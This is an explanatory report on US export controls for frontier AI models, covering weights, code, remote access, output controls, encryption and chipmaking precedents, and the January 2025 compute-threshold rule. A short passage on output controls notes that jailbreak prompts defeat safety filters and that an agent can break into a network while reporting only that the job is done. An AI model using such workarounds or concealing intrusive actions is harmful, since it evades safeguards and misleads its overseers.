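# Export controls on frontier AI models: what a ban would cover and whether allies would follow

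## Export controls and the parts of an AI model they could cover

An export control is a law that requires government permission before a listed item goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and encryption software. More recently, the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips from China. It has also tried to control AI models themselves. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Both measures targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

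The effect of an export control on an AI model depends on its scope. A "ban on exporting a model" could mean a ban on sending the model file abroad or a ban on letting people in other countries use the model through a website, and those are very different laws. The effect also depends on whether partner countries impose similar controls, since a buyer refused in one country can try another.

### How a US control works

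The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for civilian items with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out what exporters may not do, exporters need no license unless the regulations require one. Whether they need one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. It can also depend on the exporter's own conduct, such as financing a foreign weapons program.

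An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and BIS defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Each entry on BIS's list of controlled items has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether a license is required, so the same machine may need a license for China but not for Canada. A license exception may still remove the requirement if the exporter meets its conditions. Separate rules bar sales to particular users and for particular uses, even of items that aren't on the list.

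According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. A German company that sends an American item on to Brazil is therefore making a "reexport" and may need a US license. Foreign products also fall under the EAR if controlled American content exceeds a certain share of their value, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination.

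Published technology and software generally fall outside the EAR, which is a large and deliberate gap. "Published" means made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting on a public website is enough. The EAR therefore doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that needs a license to send its weights to one customer in Toronto can avoid the requirement by posting them publicly. BIS has made a few exceptions, and still controls some encryption software, and files from which a machine tool can make a gun, after they appear online. It could presumably do the same for weights, though no rule could recover the copies that people had already downloaded.

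### Foreign staff, foreign factories and letters to one company

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for ECRA defines an export as either sending an item out of the country in any manner or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone other than a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, so an engineer with a green card does not count. A company counts as foreign if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

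The deemed-export rule applies to technology and source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, but not to object code, the compiled version that a computer executes. It also applies only when the technology or source code is revealed to a foreign person, through inspection or an exchange.

A foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The EAR contain several of these rules, each covering different products and different destinations or buyers. Under one of them, a chip made in an Asian factory falls under US jurisdiction if the factory's essential equipment derives from specified US technology and the seller knows that a certain kind of blacklisted company is a party to the deal. As of August 2026, the regulations also included a rule for AI, which covers certain model weights produced at a foreign facility equipped with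 controlled chips, even if the weights are later fine-tuned, and applies to all destinations. It was part of the January 2025 rule that Commerce announced it would not enforce. Commerce had not formally rescinded that rule, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, so the text remained in the regulations.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company immediately, without a public rule. According to BIS guidance (2024), each letter specifies which items or activities need a license, how to apply and how officials will judge applications. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as violating any other license requirement. One provision authorizing these letters applies when BIS finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries,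 including China and Russia.

These letters often come before a general rule. BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, before that October's restrictions on chip exports to China, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The government does not publish the letters. They usually target sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular counterparties in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the same form but covered every foreign national in the world.

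### Weights, source code, remote access and outputs

A frontier model is not a single object, and a control has to attach to some part of it.

The weights fit export law best. They are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the actual technology item. A license requirement on weights stops a developer from installing its model in a foreign data center or giving the file to a foreign partner. It does not stop ordinary foreign users from reaching the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends it prompts), because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control immediately restricts the developer's own foreign researchers, perhaps including those who would fix the flaw that worried the government.

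Source code here means the programs that train and run the model. Controlling it protects know-how, because a foreign laboratory that obtained a leading developer's training code would avoid much trial and error. The laboratory would still have to find the data and pay for the computing, and it would end up with its own model rather than the developer's. The bigger weakness of controlling source code alone is that it leaves the finished model exposed, since someone who already has the weights and knows the network's architecture can write new code to run them.

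Remote access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay where they are. Nearly all foreign use of closed models happens this way. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of a technology. A control on remote access stops foreign customers immediately, but it cannot stop anyone who already has a copy of the weights. It also cannot take back what users have learned, including through distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Whether existing law allows such a control is disputed, because BIS has traditionally not treated the use of cloud software as an export.

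Export controls could also cover a model's outputs. If technology is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, some answers could qualify on their own, such as Rozenshtein's example of answers that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. This approach avoids one legal difficulty because the user plainly receives the answer, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes. It is also the narrowest of the four approaches, because a foreign user could still ask about tax law or protein folding. But someone has to name the controlled item that the information helps develop or use, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June letter named none.

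An output control also depends on filters that check each answer as the model produces it. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, defeats the filter and therefore the control. Output controls can miss what agents do, because a model that breaks into a network on a user's instructions may return no technical information, only a message that the job is finished.

### Why chips are easier

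Chip controls are the obvious precedent for model controls, and a fair amount of the confidence in model controls seems to come from them. It helps to compare each step of a chip's path from the factory to the buyer with what happens to a model file.

A handful of companies design the leading AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so a government has few firms to watch. Because chips are physical, officials can count them, inspect them at a port and ask later whether they are still in the building where the buyer promised to put them. A serious AI data center needs thousands, which makes a large diversion hard to hide, though smugglers do get chips through. The customers are also few enough that BIS can write a rule about corporate parentage. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that a company needs a license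 for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. When enforcement fails, the damage is limited because smugglers get only the chips they move and have to take the same risk again to get more.

Model weights are very hard to control because training produces a single file that is easy to copy and can be sent over a network without passing through customs. Each copy performs exactly as the original does. A single leak can supply everyone who has the hardware to run the model, and a government cannot recall the file afterward. A control on weights therefore has to prevent every leak, and in practice it is about as strong as the developer's own security. Running the model also requires chips, so a government that restricts both weights and chips can limit a thief's ability to use a stolen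 model at scale.

Remote access, by contrast, is easy to cut off but hard to restrict by nationality. The developer can withdraw it in minutes and restore it just as quickly, with no copies to recover. Anthropic received the June 2026 order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and, by Rozenshtein's account, had withdrawn both models within hours. But it withdrew them from Americans as well, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An internet address suggests where someone is, not their citizenship, and common software can disguise the location. Other companies also build products on a developer's API, so a single business account may serve thousands of people the developer never deals with directly. A model provider under an access control therefore has to vet users continually, whereas a chip exporter vets its buyers once per sale. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig,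 in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

### Five cases under four controls

Suppose that the United States requires a license for one frontier model, for every foreign destination and every foreign person, with no exceptions. Suppose too that the law treats weights as technology and that Congress has settled that the government can control remote access. The table shows how the control would apply in five cases, depending on which part of the model it covers.

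| Case | Weights | Source code | Remote access | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German engineer in Munich | License to send her the file | License to send her the code | License to give her an account | License only for answers that contain controlled technology |
| German employee of the developer in San Francisco | License to show him the weights (deemed export to Germany) | License to show him the code (deemed export) | License, if the rule goes by nationality | License for controlled answers (deemed export) |
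| American in Munich | License, because the file leaves the country | License, because the code leaves the country | License if the rule goes by place, none if it goes by nationality | License for controlled answers, because they leave the country |
| US firm's Canadian subsidiary | License | License | License | License for controlled answers |
| Copy of the weights on a server in Ireland | License to put it there | No effect on the weights; license for the code that runs them | Effective only while the developer controls the server | Uncertain, because the server generates the answers abroad |

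If the employee in San Francisco has a green card, he is not a foreign person, and nothing in his row applies to him. Even without a green card, he would fall outside the deemed-export rule if lawyers classed the weights as object code, although sending the same file to Munich would still be an export. He may also work at the company for years without handling the weights, using the model through an internal interface much as a customer would. In that case, only the controls on access and outputs affect him.

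Sending the model file to an American's laptop in Munich is an export regardless of her citizenship, because the file leaves the United States. For remote access, drafters have to choose whether to restrict by nationality or by location. A rule about foreign nationals would let her keep her account if she can prove her citizenship and the developer can check it. A rule about foreign locations would block her but allow a German tourist in New York to keep using the model.

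The Canadian subsidiary is a foreign person because it is incorporated in Canada, even though an American company owns it. If the parent had opened an unincorporated branch in Toronto instead, the branch would be part of the American company, but its Canadian staff would still be foreign persons and anything sent to them would still leave the United States. Many firms chose between these structures for tax reasons, long before anyone considered export controls on models.

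Weights on the Irish server have left the United States even if nobody reads them. The EAR exclude unclassified technology that the owner sends or stores under strong end-to-end encryption, so long as the owner does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. That exclusion would cover an encrypted backup in Dublin, but it would hardly cover a working server, which normally has to decrypt the weights to answer a prompt. If a thief put the copy there, an access control is useless because the developer cannot shut off access. The model's answers are produced by a computer in Ireland, so to control them Washington would probably have to argue that they are the direct product of US technology. BIS's definition of a direct product includes services, which makes that argument possible, but the argument would stretch a rule that BIS wrote for factories.

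### Four questions, and four responses from a partner

The same few points decided every cell of that table, and they are the ones to ask of any control on a model:

- What thing does it cover: weights, source code, remote access or outputs?
- Which models does it cover, and does it pick them by name, by the computing power used in training or by what they can do?
- Which people and places does it reach?
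- What exceptions does it allow?

These questions follow BIS's own list of deciding facts fairly closely. The main difference is that no separate question covers the purpose of the use. A general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, so drafters tend to address purpose by restricting or exempting certain users. A rule's exceptions matter as much as its main restriction. For instance, the January 2025 rule created an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out weights that are freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

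A partner state can respond to a US control on models in four broad ways, and it can pursue more than one at a time. The first is to adopt a matching control, meaning its own legal restriction on the same kind of item. US law sometimes rewards this. BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contains any controlled American content, but it drops that zero threshold if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

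A partner can also leave the control to Washington and ask for an exemption. The EAR already contain similar terms for British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch organizations, which can share controlled technology with employees from third countries without a further license if they follow agreed screening arrangements. A government that doubts it will get such terms, or doubts they will last, can instead turn to a developer outside US control, run an open-weight model or pay for a domestic one. The appeal of switching depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a supplier outside the control offers a comparable item.

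The fourth course is regulatory leverage, in which the partner uses its powers over American companies, such as market access, public contracts or competition law, to bargain over the control or impose its own conditions. The EAR do not prevent this, because complying with US rules does not excuse anyone from obeying foreign law.

An ally follows a US export control only if its government adopts a matching control. A Munich company that applies for an American reexport license is obeying US law, and so is a Dutch university that closes its accounts because an American provider told it to. Neither case shows what the German or Dutch government has decided, and if the United States withdrew its rule, no restriction would remain in either country.

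## Encryption software and chipmaking machines: when allies copied US controls and when they did not

American allies have copied US export controls before, though seldom everything Washington asked for. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad. Its allies accepted part of the plan and refused the rest, and about a year later Washington dropped most of its own restrictions. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of chipmaking machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands, the two other countries that mattered most, had their own controls in force within eleven months. The Dutch are now opposing an American bill that would make them go further.

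### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for 1990s computers to search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until 1996 US law classed encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to the campaigners who fought the controls, reports that the department turned down most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Banks got easier terms. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple often made a weaker version of their products for foreign customers. The controls restricted the export of encryption tools but let Americans send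 encrypted messages abroad. Officials hoped to delay the spread of encryption that US intelligence agencies could not break.

Software made that line hard to maintain. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book's export but classified the disk as a defense article. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained PGP, his free program for encrypting messages, although it had been uploaded only to American sites.

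### Asking other governments for the keys

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a telephone chip with strong encryption and a spare key held by the government, an arrangement called key escrow. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access, and officials turned to software and to private key holders whom the government would certify. They used export controls to induce companies to cooperate. During a transition to a worldwide system of "key recovery", a later name for much the same idea, a December 1996 rule (Federal Register 1996) raised the export limit to 56-bit products for up to two years for companies that committed to building key recovery into their products.

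The order behind that rule moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) also made the parts of export law that deal with foreign availability inapplicable to these products. President Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. The order also required officials to control encryption software for what it does rather than for the information in it, and so not to treat it as "technology". A control on model weights could take the same approach, since weights too matter mainly for what a computer can do with them.

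Key escrow depended on foreign governments' cooperation even more than the key-length limits did, because customers who disliked leaving a spare key with an approved agent could buy from a country that didn't require it. The US government therefore lobbied the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, to endorse the idea. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (March 1997) lets national policies allow lawful access to keys, but does not imply that governments should or should not legislate for it. It also asks members to avoid creating unjustified obstacles to trade. This is more neutral than the statement against key escrow that Kehl and colleagues describe. According to their account, the European Commission did reject the American proposals in a report later that year, as a threat to privacy and economic growth that would probably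 not work anyway.

### Source code in court

The controls also had a constitutional problem at home. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favor.

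In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that speakers needed official permission first. American courts allow such a scheme only with strict safeguards, and this one had few. Officials had unbounded discretion, an application could stay with the President indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it is partly functional.

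The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* notes, and the government rewrote the regulations before any higher court settled the point. Fletcher's reasoning would help an AI developer more with training code than with weights, because it rested on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read. Hardly anybody reads a file of model weights for the ideas in it.

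### Vienna, December 1998

Governments that want a common export control usually propose it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 member states in 1998. The members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, so a single member can block a change. Each country then writes the lists into its own law.

The members already formally controlled encryption of any strength, as Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters* explains, but a clause called the General Software Note exempted software on general sale to the public. The United States did not use that exemption for encryption. Its companies therefore needed a license to export mass-market products of any key length that a competitor in another member state could ship without one.

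The US government wanted to close the gap, and on December 3, 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to close part of it. They freed all products with keys of 56 bits or less. For mass-market products they set the threshold at 64 bits, which brought stronger mass-market products under control. The Commerce Department said that the deal had closed a significant loophole. Kathleen Ellis (1998), a privacy campaigner, forwarded the department's statement to other activists in *Commerce Press release on Wassenaar "adjustment"*, commenting that it was "really _really_ bad". Germany's economics ministry, by contrast, told the German public that the meeting had relaxed the controls and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products. The lawyer Christopher Kuner (1998), who translated the ministry's statement in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*,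 took "certain states" to mean the United States.

Each account is accurate but incomplete. The allies did agree to a matching control on strong mass-market encryption, but they refused the escrow scheme that Washington had promoted for five years. They also left free public-domain software outside the lists, so the downloadable version of PGP probably stayed exempt. The 64-bit limit they conceded would lapse after two years unless all the members agreed to renew it. The need for consensus usually makes it hard to add a control, but here it allowed any single member to end one by refusing to renew it.

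### Why Washington gave up

The United States abandoned the policy before the two years were up. In September 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan. A year later the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail products. On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which let companies sell encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to any non-government buyer outside a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post open-source encryption code for anyone to download if they told the bureau where it was.

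The United States had set out to bring its allies up to its own standard, but that October the bureau loosened the rules again, this time to keep pace with new European Union regulations. It dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the fifteen EU members and eight other countries. Wassenaar's members later removed the 64-bit limit, and a U.S. Department of Commerce rule of June 6, 2002 made the same change in US law.

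Foreign competition and easy copying undermined the US controls on encryption. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and they found the products comparable in quality to American ones on average. Once someone uploaded encryption code, people anywhere could download it, and they could legally carry the same code across a border in a printed book. Industry could also cite to Congress a 1998 projection by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, though the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was. Kehl and colleagues, who report both studies, also describe a harm that nobody counted at the time. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still force some phones and websites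 to fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and then break them within hours.

Officials never conceded that the controls had failed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) argued that most foreign producers were in countries that shared American security concerns, and that the controls still served their purpose. The report's own licensing figures make that hard to believe. In fiscal year 2000 the bureau approved 842 applications worth about $1.9 billion and denied nine, worth about $3 million, so by then it was mostly keeping records. A fairer defense of the policy is that it achieved the delay the government had wanted, because for several years much of the software on sale abroad was weak enough to break.

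### Sixteen weeks to a chip-tool agreement

The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The machine contained too little American technology for the United States to stop the sale itself. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export license lapsed.

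On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The rule went beyond the internationally agreed control lists, as Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) points out, and no ally had joined it. American toolmakers had to leave part of the Chinese market at once, and Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken their place. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that the policy could have "backfired disastrously" if they had.

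President Biden met Rutte and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately in January 2023 to press for tighter controls. On January 27, sixteen weeks after the American rule, officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington but did not announce it. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023) relied on people familiar with the talks. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. Rutte would say only that the subject was sensitive, Fortune (2023) reported, and ASML said it did not know what the governments had agreed. The Dutch government published its plans on March 9 (JD Supra). Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

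Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment, including cleaning and etching tools as well as lithography machines. The Dutch list was shorter and centered on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, from the NXT:2000i upward. Both governments wrote license requirements that did not name China, and decided applications themselves. The American rule restricted what US citizens could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, as well as what companies could ship. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands placed a similar restriction on its own citizens, and ASML's engineers went on servicing machines in China.

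The Dutch list initially left out two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States restricted them, citing some American parts in the machines. Members of the Dutch parliament raised concerns about sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licenses from two governments at once. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own list. It copied the American wording in the relevant passages, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited security as the reason. The change also returned decisions about Dutch machines to the Dutch government, which may have made it easier to win domestic support.

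### Quantum computers and a reward for matching

A gentler way of getting allies to match controls emerged the same month. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 nobody expected it to approve lists aimed partly at itself. So a group of like-minded members agreed on common entries among themselves and added them to their national lists. Spain did so first, in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada were among those that followed in 2024. The entries were worded almost identically and covered quantum computers and some technology for making advanced chips. For instance, the controls apply to a quantum computer with 34 or more working qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) if its error rate is low enough.

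In September 2024 BIS added the same kinds of items to the US list, with a license requirement for nearly every destination. It also created a license exception called Implemented Export Controls, which removes the requirement for exports to countries that have adopted an equivalent control. BIS lists the eligible countries separately for each item, so if a government matches the control on quantum computers but not the one on chip technology, the exception covers only quantum computers. Japan, Britain and Canada were among the first to qualify.

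This is the clearest case on record of allies following US controls, but following was easy. Several of the countries had quantum companies to protect, and hardly any had significant sales to China to lose. The exception left each government free to decide whether and when to adopt the control. It offers little help where a country already earns a lot from the trade being restricted.

### The MATCH Act

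Chinese chipmakers bought the DUV machines that remained legal and used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. Members of Congress from both parties responded in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would extend the controls to all of ASML's immersion DUV machines. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions on equipment and servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their machines, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The House version sets the deadline at 240 days.

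The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. He told Bloomberg that the Netherlands wanted to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands but that this had to "happen on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). By November his government had formally rejected the bill. It prefers to judge exports case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country would not let others dictate its policies.

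He then raised the matter with the other EU trade ministers and won the backing of the European Commission and several large member states, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls rather than impose them. He reportedly asked the ministers in private to be discreet, to avoid provoking Washington. The White House had already told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea. The bill's chief Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, refused to soften it for them, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting.

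The lobbying has changed one provision of the bill so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, work the earlier text banned outright. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still have to vote on the package.

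### What made the difference

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, so the Dutch government's licensing decision determines whether China can buy them, and it has never allowed a sale. No country had that control over encryption in 1998, because the mathematics was public and competent programmers were everywhere. Frontier models fall between the two cases because they are hard to train but easy to copy. Most of the companies that can train one are American or Chinese, so a government in Europe or Japan has far less of its own to control than the Dutch had with lithography.

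The Dutch control left DUV machines on the market as a substitute, and Chinese buyers moved to them. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in Hindustan Times, reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate it cites, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The machines are a poor substitute, since the article also reports that only about 40 percent of the advanced chips made with them are usable, compared with a normal 80 percent. The partial control has therefore slowed China without stopping it. It has probably also helped China's own toolmakers, whose share of the domestic market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter.

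Allies also have to believe in the danger before they will copy US controls. In the 1990s many did not believe encryption was a danger, and they had reason to be wary of the controls, because the weakened software that American companies sold abroad went to German banks and French manufacturers as well as to criminals. The European Commission saw encryption as protection against spying and fraud. On chips, the Dutch have mostly accepted the American view of the threat. Klever cited security when she extended the controls, and Sjoerdsma still cites it when he argues against extending them further, because his objection is to who makes the decision.

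Cost explains much of the rest. The encryption limits hurt American exporters and helped their foreign rivals, so an ally that matched them would have given up an advantage. The chip tool controls also hurt American companies first, but the losses have since shifted to ASML in the Netherlands. China supplied a third of ASML's revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025. IO+ reports that the company's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. China may also retaliate against European industry. European critics point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. That complaint may soon weaken, since the same defense package would bar Nvidia from selling China its newer chips for at least 18 months.

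## The January 2025 US rule on model weights

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the first US export control on AI model weights. The control was a small part of a long rule about chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that month, so the control on weights never operated in practice. Its text is still the fullest US definition of which weights should need a license, who may hold them and how the holder must guard them.

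### What went on the control list

The rule created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competent team can work them out, but producing a leading model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can. BIS worried that a terrorist group with one stolen copy could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

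The agency thought a threshold below 10²⁶ would be useless, since weights below that level were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which had barely arrived, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous uses. Before the compliance date, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that every existing model fell below the threshold.

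Published weights were exempt, however much computing had gone into them. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. A developer could also modify a published model without a license, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry on the control list is the binding text.)

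The reference figure was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable published model on widely used tests. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no license. If the figure were 2 × 10²⁶, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need no license, even though it exceeded the basic threshold. The allowance for modifying a published model would also rise, to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

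BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. But the entry compares models by training operations rather than test scores, so a developer with better secret methods could have exported weights stronger than any open model. Foreign developers could also have loosened the American control by publishing good models of their own. A release such as Kimi K3, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes as a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, might have had that effect.

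The rule imposed "no new restrictions" on remote access to models through applications and APIs. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using even the most advanced models this way while the weights stayed in secure locations. Under the rule's conditions for approved foreign data centers, API access would be prohibited there only if the United States also restricted it on domestic computers.

### Counting to 10²⁶

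The entry explains how to do the count. Take a simple network with N parameters. To process one piece of training data, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations. For a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the usual estimate is:

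operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion active parameters would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion training tokens. With 40 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the threshold, so ECCN 4E091 would not cover its weights. With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, and a developer would need a license or an exception to send the weights to any country.

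A user could hardly tell those two models apart, and a developer could avoid the rule by stopping training a little early. Any numerical threshold has this problem. More seriously, the number of operations measures the computation used in training, which tracks capability well only while methods stay the same. Cleaner data or a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from fewer operations. Letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers can also improve its results without adding to the count. Mittelsteadt objected that heavy training does not by itself make a model "intelligent or risky".

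BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The proxy has a practical advantage over testing what a model can do, because developers set a computing budget before they start and so know in advance whether the finished weights will need a license.

The drafters also anticipated that developers might use distillation to keep a model's count low. Under the entry, if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. So a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on the answers of a closed model that took 8 × 10²⁵ to train, would count as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall under the control, even though neither training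 run reached the threshold alone. If the other model's weights had been open, the 8 × 10²⁵ would not have counted.

### Weights trained or stored abroad

A rule that stopped at the US border would have encouraged developers to train elsewhere, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule to cover weights above the threshold produced in any foreign data center with controlled chips. In practice, that included most places where anyone could train such a model. A French laboratory that trained one in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license to give the weights to a Polish company. The rule also covered transfers within a country, so an Indian laboratory would have needed a license to give its own model to another company in Delhi.

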